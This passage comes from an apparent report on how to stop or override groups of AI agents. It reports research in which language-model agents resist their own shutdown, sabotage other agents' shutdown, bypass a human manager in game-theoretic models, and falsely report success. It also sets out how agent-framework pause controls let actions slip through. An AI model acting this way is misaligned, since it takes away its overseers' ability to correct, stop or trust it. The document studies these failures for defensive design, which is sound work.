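None of these studies tested purchasing agents, but an agent told to secure scarce parts might well order early if it knew a freeze was near. The company could tell its staff the thresholds and hide the running total from the agents. It should also set the thresholds for mild and severe steps far apart. For example, it could pause all payments for 15 minutes when spending with new suppliers reaches twice the normal daily level, and stop them for the day only at five times the normal level.

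Thresholds in dollars would go out of date as the company grew, as the Dow Jones thresholds did. A threshold set as a multiple of normal spending would adjust automatically, but an attacker who raised spending slowly would raise the threshold too. The company could guard against this with a fixed upper limit that only a person can change.

Whether to pause agents also depends on the time of day. US exchanges do not impose the 7% and 13% halts after 3:25 p.m., so that the market can close in an orderly way at 4 p.m. Pausing the purchasing company's payments ten minutes before the bank's daily deadline could delay every invoice due that day. The company might accept that delay for a suspected fraud but not for an unexplained rise in spending.

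After a halt, US exchanges reopen each stock through an auction, which collects orders before any trade takes place. Since October 2020, some related futures contracts have resumed trading five minutes before shares can reopen, which gives traders an early indication of prices. The auction's design also seems to matter. In March 2020, exchange-traded funds whose auctions could be extended if prices moved outside set limits were less likely to hit another trading pause soon afterwards than funds without that safeguard.

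The purchasing company could copy the auction by letting its agents propose orders during a freeze but not pay for them. The supervising layer could then examine all the proposals together, which is its best chance to find a dangerous combination. If the proposals looked safe, it could release ten agents with low payment limits, and the rest once those ten had worked normally for an hour.

The SEC order also requires the exchanges to review the rules after any market fall of more than 5%, even if trading is not halted. A company that reviewed only the times it froze its agents would never learn that a threshold was too high.

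### Agents that depend on the one that stops

A trader can usually place the same order 15 minutes later, but stopping an agent may leave others without something they need. Suppose six purchasing agents need B's approval to finish their orders, and each loses 1 a day while B is stopped. In the original group of A, B and C, stopping B now costs 9 rather than 3. If nothing depends on A, the company should stop A instead, at a cost of 8.

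Stopping an agent can also raise the risk from the others. Suppose A checks each new supplier against a sanctions list before B pays it. The risk of 1 for B alone is correct only if somebody does those checks. If the manager stops A while suppliers can still register through the company's website, B will pay firms that nobody has checked. B's risk might then be 4, over the limit of 2.

Assume-guarantee reasoning proves each part of a system safe on the condition that the other parts do their jobs. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reports that researchers had applied it to groups of agents but not yet to shields. Overriding one agent can remove a condition that the safety proofs for the others rely on. The company should therefore record what each agent relies on the others to do, and check that record before it stops one of them.

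Factored shields offer some protection against this problem. Because a robot's request to leave may fail, each shield keeps other robots out of that robot's square until it has gone. Purchasing agents could follow a similar rule and commit money only after they receive the approval they are waiting for. Stopping the approver would then delay their orders without leaving them with debts.

If there is time, the manager can stop an agent in stages. She first blocks it from taking on new work, then gives its unfinished work and any safety checks to a person or another agent, and only then shuts it down. If the company is losing money every minute, she may have to stop the agent at once and pause the agents that depend on it.

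### Fairness to the principal

So far the company has counted every gain and loss as its own. But A might work for the purchasing department and B for finance, or the two agents might belong to different companies on a shared platform. Stopping B causes the smallest total loss, but B's principal bears all of it, even though both agents stayed within their permissions and have equal shares of the risk.

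Shapley shares are more useful for dividing the cost of a stop than for choosing which agents to stop. The company can stop whichever agents cost least to stop, then divide that cost among the principals according to their agents' shares. In the first example, stopping B costs 3 and the shares are equal, so A's principal would pay B's principal 1.5. With D in the group, stopping B and D costs 6. A's principal would bear 60% of that, or 3.6, and pay half of it to each of the other two principals. A's principal would still be better off than if A had been stopped, because A continues to earn 8.

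This division treats the danger as nobody's fault. If A's principal had secretly given A access it should not have had, B's principal could reasonably object to paying anything.

Without compensation, a rule that always stops the least valuable agent would repeatedly burden the smallest departments or companies. It would also reward principals for exaggerating what their agents are worth. Compensation removes some of the unfairness, but principals could still exaggerate to claim larger losses. The company can limit this by basing each agent's value on the past savings recorded in the accounts instead of its principal's estimate.

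## Do agents that accept overrides alone still accept them in a group?

Choosing which agent to stop is useful only if that agent lets its supervisor stop it. AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets a person decide, correct it or switch it off instead of acting first. An agent with no survival instinct can still resist being switched off. If its only goal is to buy parts, staying on helps it reach that goal because it can't buy any once it's off.

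### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this incentive as a game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the human but isn't sure whether the action would help or harm her.

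Suppose a purchasing agent is considering a bulk order. It estimates a 70% chance that the order will save the company $300 and a 30% chance that it will cost the company $500. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $500 = $60 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the agent's manager always knows which orders are good, waiting for her decision is worth 0.7 × $300 = $210 on average, because she approves the good orders and blocks the bad ones. The agent therefore does best by waiting, even though the order is probably good.

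An agent would gain nothing by asking if it were certain about the order, or if the manager's answers had nothing to do with the order's value. If she approved half of all orders at random, waiting would be worth only $30. If she were wrong about a share e of orders, good and bad alike, waiting would be worth $210 − $360e, which is more than $60 as long as e is below about 42%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer its passenger an off switch.

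Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give an exact limit for the case in which the agent's estimate of the benefit follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Waiting is at least as good as the other two options when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Here μ is the average benefit the agent expects, and σ is the standard deviation of its estimate, which measures how unsure it is. β is the human's tendency to make mistakes. She approves an action whose true value is u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), so she is nearly always right when β is close to zero and chooses almost at random when β is very large. For any β, she makes fewer mistakes when u is further from zero.

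The limit comes from comparing waiting with acting. Waiting gains when the human blocks a harmful action and loses when she blocks a good one, so the difference in value is the average of

−u/(1 + e^(u/β)) = −e^(−u/2β) × u/(e^(u/2β) + e^(−u/2β)).

Multiplying a bell curve by e^(−u/2β) moves its centre from μ to μ − σ²/(2β) and changes its height but not its shape. The remaining fraction has equal and opposite values at u and −u, so its average is zero when the new centre is zero, which happens at μ = σ²/(2β). If μ is larger, acting is better than waiting. By symmetry, an agent with μ below −σ²/(2β) does best by switching itself off.

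Suppose a purchasing agent expects an order to be worth $200, with a standard deviation of $400, and β is $200. The limit is 400²/(2 × 200) = $400, so the agent waits. After a year of similar orders, the standard deviation falls to $200 and the limit drops to $100. The agent now acts without asking, although the expected value and the manager's judgement have not changed.

This is reasonable if the agent has really learned that much. But the formula uses the agent's own estimate of its uncertainty, so an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask either. Making the agent doubt everything wouldn't solve this, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent produces the most value when its stated uncertainty matches its real uncertainty. Exaggerated doubt does more harm when the agent has more actions to choose from, as an agent doing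 office work usually does.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that the bell curve and this formula for human error are typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation, that the agent can learn what the human wants only from her decision. An agent with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and decide for itself.

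### Two agents and one manager

Agrawal and colleagues extended the game to a firm with two advertising campaigns. Each agent controls one campaign and can launch it, ask the marketing manager, or scrap it. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns that campaign's profit, u₁ or u₂. If both run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂.

Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other campaign to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The units could be tens of thousands of dollars. The manager knows the true profits but often makes mistakes, because β is 1. The table gives the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

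| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent waits when it is alone. If agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, and the reverse is also true. This agrees with the formula, since 0.48 is just under the limit of 1²/(2 × 1) = 0.5.

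Together, they both act:

1. Acting is worth more to each agent than switching off, whatever the other does, so neither can expect the other to switch off.
2. That leaves agent 1 with two cases to consider. If agent 2 acts, agent 1 expects −0.10 from acting and −0.18 from waiting. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting. Agent 1 therefore acts in both cases.
3. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 waited, because 0.40 is more than 0.39. But it can work out that agent 1 will act, and it then expects 0.10 from acting and only 0.03 from waiting.

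Each agent acts to prevent the manager from running the other campaign by itself. If agent 1 waits, the manager might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects would lose money. Launching campaign 1 rules that out. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent would gain by changing only its own choice.

Both agents would prefer that they both wait, an outcome agent 1 values at 0.39 and agent 2 at 0.40. They also share the goal of maximizing the firm's profit. They disagree only about which campaign is better, and that is enough to make them bypass the manager.

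The manager's mistakes are also necessary for this result. If she always chose the most profitable option, waiting would never be worse than acting or switching off. With β at 1, she approves a campaign worth 1 only 73% of the time. If β were 0.4, she would approve it 92% of the time, and agent 1 would rather wait even if it expected agent 2 to act. A company can therefore make its agents more willing to wait by giving the manager more time and better information, provided the agents know that her decisions have improved.

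### When waiting survives

The problem disappears if the benefits add up, so that running both campaigns earns u₁ + u₂. Whatever agent 2 does then adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options. For example, agent 1 might expect the firm to lose 0.48 if agent 2 acts. If agent 2 does act, agent 1's values for waiting, acting and switching off fall from 0.49, 0.48 and 0 to 0.01, 0 and −0.48, so waiting is still best.

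This result holds even when the manager makes mistakes. Approving campaign 1 always changes profit by u₁, so her chance of approving it is the same whether or not campaign 2 runs. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when benefits are additive, a group is corrigible if and only if each member is corrigible alone, and the argument extends to any number of agents. Benefits are close to additive when purchasing agents buy unrelated goods from separate budgets, but not when they share a budget or a storeroom.

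When benefits don't simply add up, an agent has to consider how much its own action would contribute on top of what the other agent does. Agrawal and colleagues call their result the marginal contribution principle. If agent 2 is going to act, agent 1's contribution is

z = (value if both act) − (value if only agent 2 acts).

Agent 1 waits in that situation only if the single-agent condition holds with the mean and variance of z in place of μ and σ².

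Suppose two purchasing agents qualify for a joint discount worth 0.15 if both place their orders. Agent 1 expects its own order to be worth 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1. Alone, it waits, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If it expects the other agent to order, placing its own order adds 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 on average, which is above the limit, so it orders without asking.

The principle also explains the advertising table. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's contribution is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Agent 1 expects this to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, down from the 0.48 it expects from its campaign alone. But the variance falls proportionally more, from 1 to 0.32 if the two profits are independent, and this lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.16. Agent 1 stops waiting because its expected contribution is now above the limit. Sharing the budget leaves less at stake in the manager's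 decision, and she makes more mistakes when little is at stake.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that additive benefits are a "knife-edge" case and that even a slight departure can break the result. The effect of a departure depends on how close an agent already is to its limit. The joint discount makes an agent act without asking only if its expected value is between 0.35 and 0.5, so an agent that expected 0.2 would still wait. The shared advertising budget affects a wider range of values. If each agent expects its own campaign to earn some amount and the other to lose the same amount, both acting is an equilibrium whenever that amount is at least 0.3.

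Their definition of incorrigible also includes an agent that switches itself off when it should have asked. A supervisor would worry much less about that, but a company could still lose a good order because nobody proposed it to the manager.

### What the game leaves out

Except for the additive result, the analysis covers two agents and one human. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and don't change their beliefs. Each of these assumptions affects the outcome.

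Suppose the agents in the advertising example chose in turn, and each choice was visible and final. If agent 1 went first, agent 2 would copy its choice. Agent 1 would expect 0.39 from waiting and −0.10 from acting, so both agents would wait. If agent 2 went first instead, agent 1 would act whatever agent 2 did, so agent 2 would act too. Letting agents see one another's choices can therefore restore the manager's control, but whether it does depends on who goes first.

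The assumption that beliefs stay fixed is harder to accept. Each agent knows what the other believes, and they disagree about both campaigns, yet neither doubts its own beliefs. If they compromised and expected both campaigns to earn zero, with the same standard deviation as before, both would wait. Real agents could exchange their reasons, though they could also misrepresent them.

The game describes incentives, and nobody has shown that agents built on language models weigh their options this way. The game also assumes that an agent can bypass the manager, which a company may be able to prevent by technical means. Agrawal and colleagues suggest keeping benefits approximately additive, or rewarding agents for coordinating on waiting. With the figures in the table, a penalty of 0.1 for acting without asking would make waiting each agent's best choice, whatever the other did. For the penalty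 to work, the company would have to detect every such action, and the agents would have to treat the penalty as a real loss. Separate budgets would be simpler, if the company could afford to give up the savings from a shared one.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent that accepts overrides today may also learn to avoid the situations in which people interrupt it. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, because an interruption usually changes the reward. In a group, an agent can also learn from interruptions of other agents.

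*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both cars earn rewards for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the first car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam's brakes still work, but he no longer dares to use them, even when there is snow on the road.

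Earlier work by Orseau and Armstrong called a single agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't prevent it from learning the best behaviour for a world without them. That definition doesn't carry over to groups, because the best behaviour for one agent depends on what the others do, and agents that learn together may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require two things of the learning process, whatever the rule for interrupting and whatever behaviour the interruption imposes:

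- **Exploration:** the agents keep trying every combination of actions in every situation, even as the probability that they obey an interruption rises towards 1.
- **Independence:** given the agents' current estimates, the situation and the action taken, the way an agent updates its estimates does not depend on the probability of interruption.

Whether a group meets this definition depends on what its members can observe. "Joint action learners" see what every agent did. An interruption changes which actions the agents take, but not the reward for a given combination of actions, so these agents still learn the correct value of each combination. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners meet the definition if they explore enough and use a suitable learning rule, such as Q-learning.

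The same conditions are not enough for "independent learners", which see only their own actions. The paper proves this with a game in which two agents earn a reward only when their choices match. In a purchasing version, one agent might order bolts and the other nuts, each in metric or imperial sizes. The nuts agent normally chooses metric 90% of the time. If a manager overrides half of its orders and always imposes imperial, metric nuts arrive only 45% of the time. The bolts agent, which nobody has overridden, then learns to order imperial because it now earns more reward that way. When the overrides end, it will keep ordering the wrong size until it relearns.

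The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether any of them was interrupted, and to exclude the interrupted steps from every agent's learning. The bolts agent would then learn only from steps in which the nuts agent was not interrupted, and would see metric nuts 90% of the time. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee for independent learners.

In a large group, the remedy could make agents discard most of their experience. If the manager interrupted each of 100 agents independently on 1% of steps, all of them would have to discard about 63% of their experience, and at 5%, more than 99%. The exploration used in the proof also declines very slowly. Under one of its schedules, 100 agents that had been in the same situation a million times would still choose at random about 87% as often as at the start. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the schedule for an operator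 who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect faster schedules to work in practice.

The timing of an override also matters. In the paper's model, whether an action is interrupted doesn't depend on how it turns out. If the manager instead marked orders as interrupted only after they had gone wrong, discarding those orders would remove the failures from the agents' experience, and the agents would learn that such orders never fail. A company should therefore discard the steps in which it blocked an order beforehand, but keep those in which it undid one afterward.

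This advice seems to conflict with the off-switch game, in which an agent accepts the switch because the human's decision contains information about what she wants. An agent that discards every override learns nothing from it and may propose the same bad order again. The two ideas are compatible if the agents learn why an order was wrong but not when the manager tends to intervene. She could record the reason for each override, and engineers could add it to the agents' instructions or training.

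These proofs apply to agents that store their estimates in a table and face a finite number of situations, each fully visible to them. The proofs do not cover neural networks, including language models. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network might fit too closely to the situations that interruptions push agents into.

### Agents that protect other agents

Financial Express reports that, in a September 2026 study of 17 language models by Amelie Knecht and colleagues, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the agents had nothing to do except examine their surroundings, and giving them an unrelated task almost eliminated the interference. The 38.3% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would interfere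 while doing ordinary work.

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz report in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that all eight models they tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, although nobody had asked them to. Kahn (2026) explains in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the tests took place in a fictional company where doing the assigned job faithfully would shut the other model down, so they show that models can behave this way but not how often they would in a real company.

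*Peer Preservation in LLMs* independently repeated parts of the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study with five of the same models. It confirmed that models protect other agents, and do so more when the two have worked well together, but 50 runs per condition were too few to confirm the size of the effect. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers also got different results when they retested it with the same set-up, perhaps because its developer had changed the model.

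The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, the difference between protecting an agent and protecting a person was not significant. This makes special loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation and suggests a more general reluctance to harm a colleague, though neither study identified the cause.

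Some models resist shutdown even when no other agent is involved. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of which sometimes resisted shutdown to finish a simple task. Perez puts the highest rate at 97% of runs. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and on where the instruction to allow shutdown appeared. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that results from this test environment are too confounded to be strong evidence of a drive to survive, since a model may be unsure which of two conflicting instructions to follow. Kahn reports Google DeepMind research in which resistance almost vanished once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. The leader of the Berkeley and Santa Cruz team says that team's prompts contained no such language.

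The difference between how an agent behaves alone and how it behaves with other agents matters more to the purchasing company than any of these rates. Kahn reports that in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when it knew of another agent, and in 1% when it did not. A company that had tested the model only by itself would have concluded that it almost never resists shutdown.

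The company could make the same comparison with its own agents. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a test that inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's real work to see what the agent does next. The agent can check the request's digital signature to tell whether it is genuine. The method tests one agent at a time, but the company could use some recordings in which the agent works alone and some in which it works with other agents. If resistance rose from 8.4% to 38.3%, about 30 runs of each kind would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% with the same probability would take nearly 800 runs of each.

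These experiments give the company another reason to keep off switches out of its agents' control. According to etailment, interference in the 17-model study fell considerably when the test environment presented shutdown as routine. The company could make shutdown routine by stopping and restarting a few agents every day, so that a stop order would not usually end an agent's work permanently.

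## Does an override take effect in time?

Even an agent willing to obey a stop order can do a lot of damage before the order reaches it. The delay has three parts. Detection lasts from the first harmful action to the alarm, decision from the alarm to the order, and execution from the order until the last action has taken effect.

Suppose a fault makes all 100 purchasing agents pay false invoices at three a minute each, far above their usual 20 payments a day. The monitor raises an alarm after 60 seconds, the manager takes 45 seconds to decide, and her order takes another 15 seconds to reach every agent. In those two minutes the agents make 100 × 3 × 2 = 600 payments. If each is for $500, the company loses $300,000.

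Each second of delay costs $2,500, no matter which step causes it. Sending the order ten seconds faster would save $25,000, and removing the manager's 45-second decision would save $112,500.

Each agent's $10,000 limit caps the loss. At $500 a payment, an agent reaches its limit after 20 payments, or six minutes and 40 seconds, so a stop that takes longer saves nothing. To lose no more than $50,000, the company must complete all three parts within 20 seconds. Nobody can reliably read, understand and act on an alarm that quickly, so software has to pause the agents first. The manager then decides whether to end the pause.

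Detection can take far longer than a minute. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent's hack of an Australian national healthcare database became known in September 2026. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* dates what seems to be the same incident to June. OpenAI may have known before the public did, so the gap only roughly indicates how long detection took. A security executive told ITPro that agents sometimes report success after doing something nobody intended, so a company can't rely on their reports to detect problems.

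The decision to override can fail even when detection works, as it did in June when OpenAI's staff traced an alert and let the evaluation continue. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is that staff should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This default is useful because the activity stops if nobody answers. But 30 minutes would be much too long for the purchasing company, whose agents could spend their whole $1 million in under seven minutes.

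### How many agents can one person supervise?

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied how people control robots, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise. Suppose an agent runs for 10 minutes by itself and then needs one minute of a supervisor's attention. Its full cycle is 11 minutes, and she is busy with it for one of them, so

fan-out = (10 + 1) / 1 = 11.

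While she deals with one agent, the other ten keep working, and she returns to the first just as it needs her again. The company would need 100 / 11 ≈ 9.1 supervisors for its 100 agents, so it would have to hire ten.

This figure assumes that the agents need help in an orderly rotation. If both times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), several agents will often need her at once, and an agent will wait a little over two minutes on average. With five agents per supervisor, the wait would drop to about 28 seconds, but the company would need 20 people. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit on how many agents one person can handle, and a company that cares about delay should plan for fewer agents per supervisor.

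Fan-out, the number of agents one supervisor can manage, does not help when a common cause makes every agent need attention at once. If ten supervisors each have ten agents and handle one a minute, the last agents wait nine minutes, and by then they have reached their spending limits. The supervisors need a single order that freezes the whole group, after which they can examine the agents one by one.

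The calculation also assumes that a minute of the supervisor's time produces a minute of real checking. People tend to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. A supervisor who approves everything in five seconds has a high fan-out but provides almost no protection.

### What happens when people approve agents' actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests to take a single action, but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents. The high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, since most commands are harmless, but the company also ran an experiment to measure how often people notice a harmful one.

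A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. During each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught six that it allowed. Using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, so human review would have added less than one percentage point.

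These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own files. Each tester also faced only one dangerous command. Even so, the catch rate would have to be several times higher before requiring a person to approve every action looked like a strong safeguard. Under the costs used earlier for allowing a payment, asking about it or blocking it, a $20 review that caught 13.6% of frauds would never be worth its price.

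Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automated check by default, instead of asking the user to approve each action. If the check blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. This at least directs people's attention to sessions where something unusual has already happened.

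Before the change, many users had already stopped approving each action. An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in roughly 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users, Blockchain News reports. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in.

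Someone watching an agent has to react before its turn ends. The median turn in that study lasted 45 seconds, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki, so a person who takes a minute to react would be too late for more than half of the turns. The study counted interruptions but didn't measure whether they came in time to prevent anything.

The purchasing company could instead have software check each payment and have the manager review a daily plan that lists the suppliers, the totals and any unusual orders. Claude Code's users pushed back far more often on plans than on single actions, although plans may contain more to disagree with. The company could also copy the experiment by occasionally slipping in false invoices, with their payment blocked, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

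### Can an agent act while it is paused?

A supervisor may decide quickly and correctly but still be too late because the control meant to pause the agents doesn't work. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the controls in six widely used frameworks for building AI agents. Five can hold an action until a person approves it, but in all five, an action on one branch of a task could go ahead while another branch was waiting for approval.

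In the purchasing company, the manager might reject an order and then find that a related payment had gone out while she was reading the request. Reacting faster would not have helped her. In Khan's tests, the other action finished before the framework let anyone answer.

The tests used small programs with no AI model, so a model's unpredictable behaviour could not affect the results. Khan compared what each control did with what a person would reasonably expect it to do.

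| Control | What the manager would expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | Nothing that needs approval happens until she decides | Another branch's action went ahead in all five frameworks that have this control |
| Reject | The rejected action never happens | It could already have happened |
| Resume | Each action happens once | Two of five frameworks repeated an action they had completed before the pause |
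| Cancel | Nothing more happens once she sees that the run has stopped | In all six, some kinds of action could still finish afterwards |
| Time limit | Nothing happens after the deadline | In four of six, an action could still take effect |

Most of the frameworks' makers never explicitly promised these guarantees, but Khan claims that the controls' names and documentation lead people to expect them. The results also differ between frameworks, which suggests that at least some of the faults are avoidable.

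Khan then connected real models to one of the frameworks and gave them three tasks that tend to trigger the approval fault. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. The rate ranged from none of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. The rate depended entirely on how often the model issued the actions together, because the framework let one of them through every time that happened.

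Khan chose those tasks to make the fault likely, and GPT-4o is an old model. On a separate set of customer-service tasks that Khan had not written, two models usually took consequential actions one at a time, and the combination from the first experiment never appeared. But GPT-4o issued two consequential actions together in nine of its 52 batches of actions that needed approval. The fault therefore seems uncommon in ordinary work, but that depends on how the models tend to act, which may change with the next version. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related faults, but none describes an action that went ahead while someone was deciding on it.

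Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program outside the framework that every action must pass through before it can affect anything. SoundGate holds an action until someone decides on it, refuses it if it is rejected, does not let it through twice, and refuses anything that arrives after a cancellation. With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. It added about a thousandth of a second to each action and could process about 12,000 actions a second, while the purchasing agents would send only five a second even during the runaway.

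The guarantee holds only if the agents have no other way to act. If one of the purchasing agents could also reach the bank through a web browser, it could make a payment that bypasses the gate. Khan built and tested the gate, so an independent trial would add confidence. The gate is similar in design to the connector that holds the agents' credentials, and the purchasing company could put both in the same program.

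More robust workflow software is not a substitute. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each finished step so that it need not repeat it. It did not repeat the completed action, but it still let another branch act during the wait for approval. (Its documentation does not suggest otherwise.)

### What else a stop has to reach

Actions that agents have already started can continue after the agents are stopped. In an example from Gulf News, an agent passes a payment instruction to another system, which may carry it out after the agent has stopped. The company then has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to cancel. If the purchasing company's bank processed payments every 15 minutes, many of the 600 false ones might still be waiting, and the override would not be fully executed until the company had cancelled them.

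The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026, ahead of formal guidance. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* says the NCSC recommends that organisations always be able to "pull the plug" and halt their agents immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that this can mean cutting the agents' network access and their communication with the systems that run their models.

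Cutting the agents' connections to the network and to their models covers more than ending their programs, because an agent that is still running can't send anything to the bank without the network or choose a next step without its model. The purchasing company should leave the supervising layer's own line to the bank open, so that pending payments can still be canceled.

The NCSC also tells organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. Khan's results support that advice.

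Agents can start other agents, and a stop has to reach those too. Khan's collection of public reports includes a cancellation that failed to reach the deepest active agent. The purchasing company should record which agent started which. It should also block new agents before it stops the existing ones, or an agent near the top of the chain could replace a helper that the company had just shut down.

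Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, can still work after the agent that used them has been stopped. The NCSC recommends that each agent have its own identity, with credentials that cover only its task and expire soon. If a key lasts an hour and the stop comes at a random moment, the key will work for another 30 minutes on average unless someone cancels it. With a five-minute key, the average is two and a half minutes. The company can also cancel every key at once, but it should know how long that takes. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests asking how long it would take to change every credential and when the organisation last actually did so.

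Half-finished work can cause errors when the agents restart. Suppose an agent orders a part, but the manager freezes the group before the agent records the order. After the restart, another agent finds no record and orders the part again. Gulf News recommends that staff check unfinished transactions and scheduled work before restarting anything. For each open order, the purchasing company would need to know whether the supplier has accepted it, whether the payment has gone out and whether its own records agree.

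### Stand-down drills

An organisation can only find out how long all this takes by trying it. Homeland Security News Wire proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. The article argues that organisations should run the drill while agents are working as a team, and should not give agents access to systems until they are sure the agents will stop.

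Drills on single agents would miss that agents may behave differently when they know of other agents, as they did in the experiments on shutdown resistance. They would also miss how long it takes for the last agent to stop, which is the time that matters. If each of the 100 purchasing agents independently has a 99% chance of stopping within ten seconds, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%. For the whole group to have a 99% chance, each agent would need a 99.99% chance.

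In a useful drill, the company would run all 100 agents at full speed on a copy of its systems, with pretend money, and stop them at a time the on-call manager didn't expect. It would record when the alarm sounded, when she gave the order and when the last payment reached the pretend bank. Staff would then try the agents' old credentials, look for helpers still running and restore the system. A drill late on a Saturday night would probably give a more realistic decision time than one on a Tuesday morning.

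A few successful drills would be weak evidence that overrides work reliably. Even after 30 successes in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be almost 10%. Drills are better at finding particular faults, such as a key that still works after an override, than at showing that none remain.

### Harm that no stop can reverse

Even an instant stop comes too late if the first harmful action can't be undone. Nagaraj and Lee argue mathematically that runtime controls, which monitor agents and intervene while they work, don't change the chance that an irreversible event eventually happens. That chance depends only on the event's hazard rate, which is how often such events arise.

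When the hazard rate is a constant λ per year, the chance of at least one event in T years is

1 − e^(−λT).

Suppose the purchasing agents would make one ruinous, irrecoverable payment every ten years on average. Then λ is 0.1 per year, and the chance of at least one such payment in a decade is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. A monitor that detects the payment a second after it is sent does not change λ.

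The result assumes what Nagaraj and Lee call "commit-exogeneity", which means that runtime controls do not affect when an irreversible action becomes final. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the main question is whether the assumption is true.

An override can take effect in time for any payment that the company can hold before the money leaves. If a check catches a share c of ruinous payments, the hazard rate falls from λ to λ(1 − c). The chance of ruin over ten years would drop from 63% to about 10% with the 89% catch rate of Anthropic's automated check, but only to about 58% with the 13.6% rate of its testers. Both catch rates are for dangerous computer commands, not payments, so they only illustrate how much depends on the quality of the check.

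In Khan's experiments, a rejection made with the frameworks' own approval controls could come after the action, much as Nagaraj and Lee assume, but with the external gate the same rejection came before it. Whether their assumption holds therefore depends partly on how the controls are built.

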